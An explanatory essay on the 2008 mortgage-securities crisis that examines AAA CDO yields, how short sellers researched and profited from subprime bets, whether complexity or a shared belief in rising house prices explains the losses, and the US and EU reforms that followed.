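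Before the crisis, a margin of 0.40 percent a year looked generous for the risk of an AAA security. AAA company bonds had a ten-year default rate of 0.19 percent. If the security carried the same default risk and a default cost half the investment, the expected loss would be about 0.01 percent a year. The margin was about 40 times that, and a cautious buyer might have asked what other risks it was compensating for.

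Part of the answer may be that the securities were hard to sell. Ghent and colleagues cite a study in which only about a fifth of structured securities without a government-backed guarantee traded during the 21 months from May 2011. Trading was probably easier before the crisis, but an investor who expected to lose 1 percent of the price when selling after five years would still need an extra 0.20 percent a year, which is half of the margin.

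### Did yields reveal risks that ratings missed?

Some of the extra yield reflected risks that the rating didn't show. Ghent and colleagues found that each extra 0.10 percentage points of yield on an AAA tranche went with a 7-point higher chance of default. Yield predicted nothing useful for the lower-rated tranches in their sample, almost all of which defaulted. Researchers using other samples have found that yields at launch predicted later trouble for lower-rated tranches too, but they disagree about how well yields predicted it for AAA tranches. Cordell and colleagues found that AAA CDO tranches with higher margins had larger write-downs.

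Buyers also seem to have considered who had made the loans. Demiroglu and James (2009), in *Works of Friction?*, studied 526 Alt-A deals from 2003 to 2007. In some deals, the firm that assembled the pool had made all the loans itself and often kept the slice that took losses first. In others, it had bought every loan from unrelated lenders, who had less to lose if borrowers defaulted. By August 2009, the pools of loans the firm had made itself had lost 2.1 percent, and the pools of purchased loans had lost 4.4 percent.

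Riskier borrowers explain part of that difference, but Demiroglu and James found worse results for the second kind even after allowing for the visible features of the loans. The gap was widest in pools with many poorly documented loans, where the lender's judgment of the borrower mattered most. Investors received higher yields on these deals, and the AAA tranches had more protection, but Demiroglu and James do not claim that the extra yield was enough to compensate for the risk.

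The size of the issuer also mattered. He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, asked whether agencies gave unduly good ratings to large issuers, who brought them more business. During the boom, tranches from large issuers paid higher yields than similar tranches from small ones, and their prices later fell more. Investors therefore seem to have discounted those ratings somewhat, but by less than the later price falls justified.

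An unusually high yield thus gave a buyer some reason to look more closely. But the buyer couldn't tell from the yield what was wrong, and complexity itself did not raise yields. The signal was also weak compared with what followed, since a difference of 0.10 percentage points on $10 million is only $10,000 a year.

### The price of losing money in a slump

The extra yield could also compensate investors for the risk of losing money in a slump, which ratings don't measure. Suppose two bonds with the same rating each have a 5 percent chance of paying nothing and otherwise pay $100. The first defaults at random, while the second defaults only in a slump, which also has a 5 percent chance of happening. Ignoring interest, an investor who values a dollar twice as highly in a slump as in normal times would pay $95 for the first bond but only about $90.50 for the second.

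*Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) proves that the cheapest bond to supply at a given rating is one that defaults only in the worst slumps. A senior tranche of a large, diversified pool comes close to being such a bond. If investors pay the same price for every bond with the same rating, a seller can charge, for example, $95 for a bond worth $90.50.

To test whether investors did this, Coval and colleagues studied tranches of the CDX, an index of credit default swaps on American companies. They used stock-index options, which pay out at different index levels, to work out what investors would pay for a dollar in good times and in bad. They then modeled how many companies would default at each level of the market and how much each tranche would lose. They calculated a tranche's fair price by multiplying its payoff at each market level by the price of a dollar at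 that level and adding up the results.

The method closely matched the yield on the whole index, but not the yields on its senior tranches. An investor in an AAA tranche could have earned four to five times the margin by taking similar economic risks with stock options. The tranches still looked too expensive when Coval and colleagues assumed that the stock market could not fall more than 60 percent over five years. From 2004 to 2007, the tranches paid about the same as ordinary company bonds with the same rating, which suggests that investors priced them by their ratings.

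Economists dispute how large the mispricing was. A later model that estimates the chance of a rare disaster from option prices could explain the low margins on senior tranches before the crisis. Neither result is a direct test of mortgage CDOs, because the CDX covers company debt.

If AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs were overpriced to the same degree, a 0.40 percent margin should have been 1.6 to 2 percent. Even at 2 percent a year, a buyer would have needed more than 27 years to earn back a 55 percent loss. So a fair price for slump risk would not have protected buyers who had misjudged the chance of default.

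## Who did examine the loans, and how did it pay?

A few investors studied subprime loans, concluded that many BBB slices would fail, and bought credit default swaps that would pay out if they did. Opalesque, a hedge fund news service, reported in 2007 that these short sellers (investors who bet on a fall) had made well over $20 billion so far that year. Much of their research was cheap, and the banks that bought CDOs could have done it too.

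### What the short sellers studied

Michael Burry was a doctor who had become a hedge fund manager. In *I Saw the Crisis Coming. Why Didn't the Fed?* (2010), he describes studying the public regulatory filings for mortgage securities and warning clients in 2005 and 2006 that the market would melt down in the second half of 2007. House prices had risen with almost no rise in incomes, so he expected trouble when borrowers' two-year introductory rates ended and they needed to refinance.

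Michael Burry began in May 2005 with $60 million of swaps on six bonds, which he chose by reading their prospectuses, according to Shortform's *Michael Burry's "Big Short" of the Housing Market*, a summary of a book by Michael Lewis. Reading six 200-page prospectuses at two minutes a page would take 40 hours, and Burry must have read others to choose these.

Steve Eisman, who ran a fund within FrontPoint Partners, had studied loan data. *Memorandum for the Record* (Morain, 2010), the notes of an interview with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff, says that Eisman paid $10,000 for access to a Moody's database earlier in his career, as a stock analyst. The data showed that subprime borrowers refinanced very quickly. The loans looked safe only because most borrowers refinanced before they could default. Eisman said the agencies' models assumed that 40 to 50 percent of borrowers with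 adjustable-rate loans would refinance, when 80 to 90 percent did, and that the remaining borrowers caused much higher losses than the models predicted.

Eisman chose what to bet against by looking for pools with many loans in California and Florida and many borrowers who had provided little or no proof of income. The name on a bond also affected the price of betting against it. Swaps on bonds from the subprime lender Long Beach cost twice as much as swaps on bonds named after its owner, Washington Mutual, although Eisman thought the loans were equally bad.

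The fullest record of what a bet cost and earned comes from Deutsche Bank, where the trader Greg Lippmann began building his in 2005. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee, says he was persuaded by data showing that 7 percent of subprime loans had defaulted in regions where house prices had risen 13 percent, compared with 28 percent where prices had risen only 4 percent.

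If lenders lose half the value of each defaulted loan, a pool with 7 percent defaults loses 3.5 percent, in line with the forecasts of early 2007. A pool with 28 percent defaults loses 14 percent, well above the 8 percent that would wipe out an average BBB slice. These slices could therefore be wiped out without a drop in house prices.

Lippmann's position grew to $5 billion. It cost $20 million in premiums in 2006 and eventually earned Deutsche Bank about $1.5 billion. But other parts of the bank had invested heavily in mortgage securities, and the bank lost about $4.5 billion overall on its mortgage holdings in 2007.

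The hedge fund firm Paulson & Co. reached a similar conclusion. Its research indicated that flat house prices alone would wipe out BBB slices, according to *The Madness*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. Sihan Shu, who worked on the research, also saw that CDOs added little diversification. *Paulson Credit Fund Rises Fivefold on Subprime Bets* (Strasburg, 2007) reported that the firm's $4.5 billion Credit Opportunities fund had risen fivefold that year by early September. Opalesque, citing investors, put the firm's total profit from the trade at about $12 billion.

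Jamie Mai and Ben Hockett of Cornwall Capital, a small investment firm, bet against CDOs because they thought the ratings were wrong. They told the Commission that they had warned the SEC that the rating agencies were too optimistic, and that ratings had removed buyers' need to study prices or do their own checks. The Commission's chapter doesn't give Cornwall's costs or profits.

### Why the research paid for short sellers

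*Statement of John Paulson* (Paulson, 2008), given to Congress, lists the margins on one subprime RMBS from 2006. Its AAA slices paid 0.04 to 0.25 percentage points a year above a benchmark rate, while its BBB-minus slice paid 2.45 points above it. Deutsche Bank created the series that included this deal, and Lippmann called that series "generally horrible" in an email.

Suppose a swap on the BBB-minus slice also costs 2.45 percent a year. The table compares an investor who buys $10 million of this protection with one considering a $10 million AAA CDO tranche at a margin of 0.40 percent. Each spends $100,000 on research, or 250 hours at $400 an hour, and the outcome becomes clear after two years. If the mortgages fail, the BBB-minus slice loses everything and the AAA tranche loses 55 percent, the average loss on senior AAA CDO tranches.

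| | Possible buyer of the AAA tranche | Possible buyer of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Margin or premium over two years | Receives $80,000 | Pays $490,000 |
| Research correctly finds sound mortgages | Buys and ends up $20,000 behind | Doesn't bet and loses $100,000 |
| Research correctly predicts failure | Doesn't buy and loses $100,000 | Bets and gains $9,410,000 |
| Research wrongly predicts failure | Doesn't buy and loses $100,000 | Bets and loses $590,000 |

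The AAA investor loses money in every case, even when the research is right. Its benefit is an avoided loss of $5.5 million, which never appears in anyone's accounts. The short seller can make a profit of more than $9 million from its research. At these prices, a short seller could be wrong about 19 slices out of 20 and still roughly break even. Lippmann estimated a payoff of 8 to 1, about what this swap would return if the slice took five years to fail.

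But the AAA investor could also use the research to avoid a $5.5 million loss. If the research were always right, it would be worth $100,000 to that investor once the chance of failure passed 1.8 percent, compared with about 1 percent for the short seller. Those thresholds are too close for the difference in payoffs to fully explain who did the research. Beliefs mattered too, because an investor who trusted the AAA record would have put the chance of failure far below 1.8 percent, while the short sellers already suspected the loans were bad.

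Short sellers could also make much bigger bets with the same research. An investor who avoids a $10 million tranche saves at most $10 million, but a short seller who has learned that recent loans in California are bad can buy protection on many bonds, for as long as someone will sell it. Short sellers didn't have to wait for defaults, because their swaps became more valuable as other investors grew worried. Burry sold most of Scion Capital's swaps in 2007 at what he described as a substantial profit.

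### More time and an easier task

Short sellers could take months over their research, while a CDO manager often had to decide within hours. Hardie and MacKenzie point out that a chance to bet against mortgage securities was unlikely to disappear in a day. Short sellers still faced some time pressure. Kyle Bass, another fund manager, rushed to open funds for the bet in September 2006 and later told Euromoney, in *How to succeed in a crisis*, that his biggest fear had been placing it too late.

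Short sellers also had an easier task than CDO buyers, who had to judge the whole pool. A short seller could search thousands of bonds for a few weak ones and ignore the rest.

Hardie and MacKenzie note that the best-known short sellers mainly bet against RMBS, although betting against CDOs would have been more profitable. They suggest that short sellers may also have found CDOs hard to analyze. This is plausible, but Cornwall did bet against CDOs, and Eisman made many CDO trades with Goldman Sachs in 2007. Eisman also said his fund always wanted to pick its own bonds. An investor who wants to do that has a reason to prefer swaps on individual RMBS slices, even if they understand CDOs.

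One of Eisman's trades suggests that a short seller didn't always need to understand the security. In August 2007, Goldman offered him a swap on a complicated CDO of commercial mortgage securities. After a short phone call and a wait of about twenty minutes, he agreed to buy $30 million of protection at 1.95 percent, or $585,000 a year. About a month later, he asked Goldman's staff to explain what he had bought. The trade was highly profitable, although Eisman had analyzed that CDO as little as many AAA buyers had analyzed theirs. By then, the market was already falling.

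### Why prices took so long to fall

Until 2005, investors had no easy way to bet against a particular mortgage bond. Those who wanted to bet against housing usually borrowed and sold shares in homebuilders, according to the NZ Herald, but a homebuilder's share price can rise while its customers' loans go bad. Standard swaps and then the ABX had made it much easier to bet against mortgage bonds by early 2006. The Yale economist John Geanakoplos told the Commission that once pessimists can bet through swaps, prices must reflect their views as well as those of optimists who buy with borrowed money.

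However, prices barely reacted for another year. At the start of 2007, insuring the earliest BBB index was still cheap, probably in large part because of demand from CDOs. Heavy buying normally makes insurance more expensive, but CDO managers wanted to sell this insurance to fill their synthetic CDOs, so short sellers' orders did not raise the price much. Lippmann told the Commission that he bought most of his insurance from UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, the most aggressive underwriters of synthetic CDOs. In June 2006 he told a hedge fund trader that prices were flat because "the cdo machine has not slowed".

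Waiting was expensive and hard to defend to investors or managers who saw only the premiums. Lippmann's superiors questioned his position repeatedly and told him to find a way to cover its cost. He persuaded clients to make the same bet, which brought in about $200 million in 2006, ten times the year's premiums. Burry had no such income and faced constant pressure from his investors.

Some hedge funds covered the cost of insuring against mortgage losses by investing in CDOs. Suppose a fund puts $50 million into a CDO's bottom slice, which pays 20 percent a year while the mortgages perform. That $10 million a year covers the premiums, at 2.45 percent, for insurance on about $400 million of BBB-minus slices. If the mortgages fail, the fund loses its $50 million and collects up to $400 million.

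Hedge funds that also bet against other slices of CDOs bought more than half of the bottom slices issued in the second half of 2006, according to the Commission's survey. Investors in the bottom slice traditionally had the strongest reason to check the assets, but these funds could gain more if the assets failed. In ProPublica's *The Magnetar Trade*, people involved in the deals say that Magnetar, one of these funds, pressed for riskier assets in its CDOs. Magnetar denied selecting the assets and said it would have made money whether housing rose or fell.

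Critics argue such bets made the lending worse. Naked Capitalism's *FCIC Report Misses Central Issue* (2011) claims that a small investment by a short seller could create large incentives to lend to unqualified borrowers, partly because these CDOs also bought some actual BBB bonds. The Commission gives the counterargument that swaps may have reduced the need for new high-risk mortgages by giving CDOs something else to hold. Both effects are possible, and the Commission did not measure which was larger. Eisman thought short selling had probably allowed more lending, but that the market would have collapsed when it did even without the ABX.

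### What happened to people who checked and stayed out

Buyers often didn't learn what short sellers knew, even when the short seller worked at the bank selling to them. In March 2007, Deutsche Bank issued Gemstone 7, a $1.1 billion CDO. Nearly a third of its assets came from three lenders known for poor loans, and Lippmann had described some of its bonds as "crap" or "pigs". The bank didn't tell the eight investors who bought the CDO about his opinion. By July 2008, rating agencies had downgraded all seven tranches to junk.

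Some firms acted on their doubts without betting against mortgage securities. The investment firm PIMCO, which had one of the country's largest CDO management businesses, announced that it would manage no new deals, partly because the quality of mortgage securities had fallen. It thereby gave up the management fees on any new CDOs. An executive at a competing firm, Maxim Group, called pulling out of a viable deal for moral reasons "a cop-out". All eight of Maxim's mortgage CDOs later defaulted on interest payments or fell to junk ratings.

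AIG pulled back from insuring subprime CDOs after weeks of research by its own staff. Gene Park, one of the staff members, recalled a banker at another firm saying that others would take AIG's place. The research could have saved AIG far more money if the company had used it to hedge the swaps it had already sold, but AIG hedged very little of that risk.

The famous short sellers make careful research look more profitable than it was, because investors who made the same bet too early are mostly forgotten. *Paulson Credit Opportunities Fund* (2008), a blog post, says many traders and fund managers had already failed by betting against housing too soon. One of Eisman's colleagues told the rating agencies in 2003 or 2004 that their models were wrong. But from 2002 to 2005, loans did better than expected because borrowers could refinance. An investor who bet against those loans could have been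 right about the lenders' bad behavior and still lost every premium.

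## Was complexity the cause, or a shared belief about house prices?

Short sellers profited because they doubted that house prices would keep rising. If nearly everyone else believed they would, complexity may have mattered less than it seems, because buyers who understood every detail would still have bought. This view explains much of the evidence on RMBS and the people who sold them, but less of the evidence on CDOs.

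### The case for a shared belief

Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that borrowers, banks and investors all expected house prices to rise, and that their decisions made sense given that belief. If a borrower defaults on a house that has gained 30 percent in value, the lender can sell it and recover the loan, so the borrower's income hardly matters. Foote, Gerardi and Willen reject the story that Wall Street insiders used complicated securities to pass bad loans to outsiders.

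Investors also had a lot of information. Issuers published monthly data on every loan in an RMBS, and a code showed whether the lender had verified the borrower's income and assets. Investors therefore knew when they were buying loans without proof of income.

Foote and colleagues add that hiding information should have hurt sellers, as it does in the used-car market. If investors had suspected that complexity hid bad loans, the market for these securities should have shrunk, yet it grew quickly. But investors who trusted an AAA rating had no such suspicion.

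Simple loans failed almost as often as complicated ones. Among subprime loans made from 2005 to 2007, 53 percent of those with a two-year introductory rate fell at least 90 days behind at some point, compared with 48 percent of those with a fixed rate. Only 12 percent of borrowers who lost their homes from 2007 to 2010 had seen their monthly payment rise before they first fell behind.

Insiders also kept much of the risk. Just before the crisis, Wall Street dealers held $130 billion of the $476 billion of mortgage CDOs that Lehman Brothers counted, and American banks and thrifts held another $90 billion. Bear Stearns executives had put their own money into the bank's two hedge funds that ran into trouble in June 2007.

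### What analysts expected

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, separate two mistakes that investors could have made. With f for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time, they write

df/dt = (df/dp) × (dp/dt).

Investors could have underestimated how strongly foreclosures respond to prices (the first factor on the right) or misjudged where prices were going (the second).

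To see whether investors could have estimated the first factor, Gerardi and colleagues built models from Massachusetts property records for 2000 to 2004, when prices were rising, and then entered the actual prices after 2004. The models accounted for about 85 percent of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who bought with subprime loans in 2004, and 63 percent among those who did so in 2005. When the models used records going back to 1990, which include a fall in prices, the shares dropped to just over a half and a third. Investors who knew what prices would do could therefore have foreseen a large rise in foreclosures, though not the full size of the rise.

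Bank analysts did foresee it. In August 2005, Lehman Brothers estimated the losses on a pool of recent subprime loans in five scenarios.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
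| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Over the next three years, house prices did slightly worse than in the meltdown scenario. By 2008, forecast losses on similar deals ranged from 17 to 22 percent, so Lehman's estimate of the losses in a meltdown was good. But Lehman gave the meltdown a probability of only 5 percent, and the probability-weighted average of its loss estimates across the five scenarios was 6 percent.

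Analysts at other banks were also optimistic. In December 2005, analysts at one bank noted that national house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. JPMorgan's analysts kept seeing signs of a recovery after prices began to drop. They titled a September 2007 report "Near bottom on HPA" (house price appreciation), and the next report in the series began with "UGLY!"

The rating agency S&P made the other mistake. In September 2005 it tested a scenario in which house prices fell over two years, by 30 percent for half the loans in a pool and 10 percent for the rest. It predicted a loss of 5.8 percent and no downgrades of investment-grade RMBS slices. Analysts at one bank ran the same scenario and predicted a loss more than twice as large.

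These reports may not show what the analysts believed. In a comment published with the paper by Gerardi and colleagues, the economist Deborah Lucas points out that banks use research reports to sell securities, and predicting a crash would have amounted to telling clients to sell. Lucas thinks many investors recognized the danger but had little incentive to avoid it. By 2004, the extra interest on risky company debt had fallen to less than half its historical average, which suggests investors were unusually willing to take risks. The economist Calomiris likewise blames the unwise purchases on conflicts of interest between asset managers and their clients.

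### How securitization managers treated their own homes

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested whether people in the mortgage securities business saw the crash coming. They studied the homes these people bought for themselves, because a person has no sales motive in such a purchase. From the attendance list of an early 2006 industry conference, they chose 400 mid-level managers at firms that issued or invested in mortgage securities. They traced the managers' home purchases and sales in public records, and did the same for 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialize in real estate.

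Managers who expected a crash should have sold homes, or at least stopped buying second or more expensive ones. The table shows transactions per 100 homeowners in each group.

| | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bought a second or more expensive home** | | | |
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| **Sold a home without replacing it** | | | |
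| 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers bought more in 2005, close to the peak. After adjusting for age and whether people already owned several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the gap with the stock analysts was statistically significant, but the gap with the lawyers was not. The managers were especially eager buyers in Southern California, where the boom and bust were more extreme than in New York.

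The managers' home trades also lowered their returns compared with keeping the homes they had owned in 2000, and the reduction was 2.7 percentage points larger than for the stock analysts. On this measure, managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than managers at firms that invested in them. We would expect the opposite if the sellers had known better.

Bigger bonuses may explain some of the managers' home buying. Their average income at the time of a purchase rose from $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. But managers who expected a crash in their own industry should have realized that such bonuses wouldn't last. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see whether the managers had hedged in other ways, such as by betting against homebuilders' shares.

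The study gives less evidence about what the managers thought of the loans they handled. A trader could expect prices in a wealthy suburb to keep rising while knowing that many subprime borrowers had lied about their incomes. The optimism also wasn't universal. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), in a preliminary version of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, found that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitization managers did.

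### How complexity could have fed the belief

*Information Failure and the U.S. Mortgage Crisis* (Levitin and Wachter, 2011) argues that markets failed to price mortgage risk because the securities were complex and too different from each other to compare. RMBS made from very large loans to good borrowers had settled into a standard form with about seven tranches. Those made from riskier loans averaged about 10 tranches in 2003 and more than 14 in 2007. The standard deals had much lower losses, but they also held much safer loans, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity.

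Levitin and Wachter don't think more data alone would have helped. A model can use hundreds of facts about each loan only if someone knows how those facts combine to cause defaults, and new kinds of loans have no history to learn from. They would therefore standardize both the loans and the securities.

They also believe that the securities helped drive house prices up. When a wave of refinancing by good borrowers ended in 2003, lenders lowered their standards to find new customers and keep up their earnings. RMBS without a government-backed guarantee grew from 22 percent of new mortgage securities in 2003 to 56 percent in 2006. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012) likewise traces the bubble to this shift, which let financial firms exploit what borrowers and investors didn't know. If this is right, the securities were partly responsible for the belief in rising prices, and both explanations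 could be true.

Foote and colleagues reply that the main tools were not new. Loans with little proof of income were common around 1990, and banks had been creating CDOs since the early 1990s. But a product can exist for years before it does much damage, and CDOs came to focus on housing debt only a few years before the crash. Foote and colleagues accept that securitization may have allowed speculation on a scale otherwise impossible, and they admit they can't explain why the bubble began when it did.

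False or missing facts about the loans could help explain why even models given the actual path of house prices predicted too few foreclosures. Gerardi and colleagues found that borrowers had taken on more debt relative to the value of their homes, partly in ways investors couldn't easily see. They say nobody has separated the effect of hidden declines in lending standards from the effect of flaws in the models. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, among many others, as evidence that selling loans to investors led to laxer screening of borrowers. Lenders who were confident about house prices would also have had less reason to screen, so this evidence fits both accounts.

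Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's theory of "neglected risks" combines both explanations. As Cheng and colleagues summarize it, people wanted safe investments and overlooked certain risks, which encouraged the financial innovation that let credit and house prices grow together. CDOs fit this description well, since their buyers overlooked the risk of a national slump in house prices.

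### Testing the two accounts

The table compares what each account predicts in its simplest form. In the first, complexity hid risks that insiders understood. In the second, insiders and outsiders understood the securities equally well, but both trusted house prices to hold up.

| | Complexity hid the risk | Everyone trusted house prices | What happened | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders' holdings | They sell the CDOs and keep few | They keep many | Dealers held $130 billion | Shared belief |
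| Insiders' homes | They stop buying | They keep buying | Managers bought more than stock analysts in 2005 | Shared belief |
| Simple and complex loans | Simple loans hold up better | Both fail when prices fall | 48% and 53% fell seriously behind | Shared belief |
| Simple and complex RMBS | Complex deals do worse | Deals with similar loans do equally well | AAA tranches of complex deals defaulted more often | Complexity |
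| Timing of the boom | Complex securities spread first | Prices rise first | Prices were rising before 2004, then both grew quickly | Shared belief at first, unclear later |
| Better loan data | Buyers avoid the losses | Buyers buy anyway | Mortgage analysts had good data and stayed optimistic, but CDO analysts didn't use it | Shared belief for RMBS, complexity for CDOs |

A shared belief about house prices is the better explanation overall, but its strongest evidence, that banks kept many of their own CDOs, counts only against deliberate deception. A bank that didn't understand its CDOs would also have kept many of them.

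CDOs are the hardest case for the shared-belief explanation. Foote and colleagues describe how mortgage analysts at the big banks modeled individual loans and could estimate how a fall in house prices would affect them. CDO analysts, both at the banks and at the rating agencies, worked separately and took their correlations from past market data, which contained no national fall in prices. At UBS, the mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small fall in prices would wipe out BBB slices, while the bank was creating CDOs from such slices and keeping large amounts of them. Foote and colleagues wonder why the two groups didn't share what they knew, and suggest that staff who saw the danger may have had no incentive to speak up or may have been ignored.

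### What would cheaper checking have found?

A buyer in 2005 who shared Lehman's views and studied an RMBS loan by loan would probably have bought its AAA slice. Even in Lehman's meltdown scenario, the pool would have lost 17.1 percent, less than the 23 percent at which the average subprime AAA slice began to lose money. Buying would usually have been the right decision, since subprime AAA slices actually lost very little.

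For a CDO made of BBB slices, the same table should have been alarming. A pool loss of 8 percent wiped out the average BBB slice, and losses were higher than that in both the pessimistic and meltdown scenarios, which had a combined probability of 20 percent. Since a fall in house prices would hit all the pools at once, most of the slices would have failed together. Even if only the meltdown would have caused heavy losses in the AAA tranches, its 5 percent probability was about 26 times the ten-year default rate of AAA company bonds. If those tranches then lost 55 percent, as senior AAA tranches of CDOs did on average, the expected loss on $10 million would be $275,000, or almost seven years of income at a margin of 0.40 percent.

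A buyer could therefore have been as optimistic about house prices as Lehman and still have rejected the CDO. This check needed only one run with falling house prices, which Hardie and MacKenzie's interviewees could do overnight. A full simulation of a CDO was impractical because it needed 100,000 runs.

But anyone who checked would have reached the wrong answer if they thought a national fall in house prices was practically impossible, as most analysts did, according to Gerardi and colleagues. More historical data might even have made them more confident. S&P rated 4,826 mortgage securities BBB between 1978 and the end of 2004. By then it had upgraded 11.1 percent of them and downgraded 2.0 percent, and only 1.2 percent had defaulted.

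A buyer can guard against this by asking how much the security would lose if house prices fell, whether or not anyone expects them to. Foote and colleagues compare bubbles to earthquakes, which nobody can predict but well-built houses can survive. For a bank, that means holding no more of these securities than it could afford to lose in a housing slump, even when its analysts think a slump is very unlikely.

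## What did the reforms after 2008 change about who checks?

After the crisis, American and European lawmakers made sellers disclose more about their loans and gave buyers fewer reasons to rely on a rating alone. The main American law was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and *Regulation (EU) 2017/2402 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sets out most of the European rules. Neither law appointed an independent party to check every pool of loans for all its buyers.

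| What was missing | Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data | US Regulation AB II; EU Article 7 | Sellers must provide standardized data on the loans (in the US, only for publicly registered securities) |
| Incentives | US and EU risk retention | Sellers must keep at least 5 percent of the risk |
| Duty | EU Article 5 | Institutional buyers must examine a security before buying it and monitor it afterwards |
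| Independence from ratings | US section 939A | Federal agencies must remove credit ratings from their rules |
| Access to loan reviews | US Rule 15Ga-2 | Sellers of rated securities must publish the findings of any outside loan review they obtain |

### What sellers and buyers must now do

A seller that keeps 5 percent of every tranche in a $1 billion deal has $50 million at stake. Cordell and colleagues expected mortgage CDOs to lose 65 percent of their value. At that rate the seller would lose $32.5 million, more than the $5 million to $12.5 million that an underwriter used to earn on a CDO of that size. The rules also limit the seller's ability to pass this risk to someone else by hedging.

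Retention should discourage sellers who know their loans are bad, but it does little to stop sellers who make the same mistake as their buyers, as UBS did with its super-senior slices. The American rule also has large exemptions. Sellers needn't keep anything if all the loans are "qualified" mortgages, which must meet standards such as proof that the borrower can repay. In 2018 a federal appeals court exempted many managers of CDOs made from company loans, because they choose loans for the CDO to buy on the open market but never own the loans.

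The European rules go further. They bar sellers from deliberately picking loans that will do worse than similar loans they keep, which is the kind of selection that creates a lemon cost. With few exceptions, they also bar sellers from putting tranches of one deal into the pool of another, which rules out most new CDOs of RMBS tranches.

Article 5 requires a European bank, insurer or pension fund to verify that the seller has kept its share and provided the required data, and to assess the loans and the rules for dividing the cash. After buying, it must run stress tests and be able to show its supervisor that it understands the security. But UBS's stress tests before 2008 were not severe enough, and a legal duty to run tests doesn't ensure that they will be.

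European sellers can also apply the label "simple, transparent and standardised", or STS, to deals that meet a long list of conditions. They may hire an outside firm to verify that a deal qualifies. The seller pays this firm, as it pays a rating agency, but the fee must not depend on the result. Buyers may consider the label but must not rely on it alone.

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act removed one of the strongest reasons for American banks to want an AAA rating. Their capital requirement for a tranche now comes from a formula based on the capital charge for the underlying loans, the share of those loans that are overdue, and the tranche's position in the order of losses. Investors can still use ratings in their own policies, and European capital rules still use them.

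Rule 15Ga-2 addresses the problem with Clayton's loan reviews, which went to the banks and apparently never reached investors. CPS Auto Receivables Trust 2024-C's *Form ABS-15G*, for example, includes an accountant's report on a pool of car loans. For such reports, accountants carry out checks the client has chosen, such as comparing the loan tape with the paperwork, and give no opinion on whether those checks are sufficient. The rule also doesn't require a seller to commission a review.

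### Why American mortgage sellers avoided the data rule

Regulation AB II, which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires sellers to disclose up to 270 facts about each mortgage, though 165 of these apply only in certain cases, such as when a loan has an adjustable rate. Sellers must file the data in a format that computers can read, when they offer the securities and in regular reports afterwards. Before the rule, American law required only summary figures for the pool, although many RMBS issuers also published data on individual loans.

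No issuer has registered an RMBS under the new rule. The SEC (2025), in a request for public comment on its disclosure rules, reports that the last registered offering was in June 2013. In 2004, 52 issuers sold registered RMBS, but only one has done so since 2009. The rest of the market has moved to private offerings, mostly under Rule 144A, which allows resale to large institutions without registration. Buyers in these deals can still ask for a loan tape, but the seller can negotiate what it contains and who sees it.

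The disclosure requirements that industry groups often blame do not fully explain why registered offerings stopped, because the offerings stopped more than a year before the SEC adopted the rule. Sellers could anticipate the rule from a version the SEC proposed in 2010, but registered issuance had already fallen to zero in 2009. Fannie Mae and the other housing agencies, which are exempt from registration, also took over most of the market. In 2024 they issued 92 percent of securities backed by single-family mortgages.

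Car lenders continued to register their securities even though they too must file data on each loan, so loan-level disclosure doesn't necessarily drive sellers away. But the list of required facts is much longer for mortgages, and some of those facts could reveal private information about borrowers.

In its 2025 request, the SEC asked whether it should change the list and how it should protect sensitive data. Its stated goal was to make registered offerings cheaper and easier while still protecting investors. Such a request changes no rules by itself, and an earlier one in 2019 stalled, according to *Concept Release on RMBS Disclosures and ABS Definition* (2025), a post on a securities law website. The comment period ended on December 1, 2025. The SEC's public file shows that officials were still discussing the subject with an industry group in March 2026.

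### Did European mortgages improve?

Lending seems to have improved somewhat after the European rules. Billio, Dufour and colleagues (2023) found in *Complexity and the default risk of mortgage-backed securities* that mortgages made after the EU announced its rules had annual delinquency rates up to 0.38 percent lower than earlier ones. In deals that met the STS criteria, delinquency rates were 0.77 percent lower, and the loans held up better in economic shocks. STS deals also had thinner junior tranches, which gave senior investors less protection, but Billio and colleagues concluded that the better loans more than made up for this.

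The two results don't show which rule helped, or whether investors did more analysis of their own. Sellers may have chosen better loans because they expected scrutiny, or because they had to keep part of the risk. Selection could also explain part of the STS result, since lenders with good loans can meet the criteria more easily. The label would then still help buyers recognize good deals, even if it didn't improve any loans.

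The improvement was also uneven. A working version of *Complexity and the default risk of mortgage backed securities* reports that loans larger than the value of the home did worse after the new rules, at least until the pandemic. The effect on RMBS as a whole was small. The paper suggests that the ban on picking bad loans and the buyers' duty to investigate may have kept many of the riskier loans out of the pools.

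European policymakers now think the rules cost too much. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter ones, supported by an impact assessment, *Review of the Securitisation Framework* (2025). Under one proposal, buyers would no longer have to verify that a seller based in the EU had kept its 5 percent and provided its data. That checking would be left to supervisors, who already oversee those sellers.

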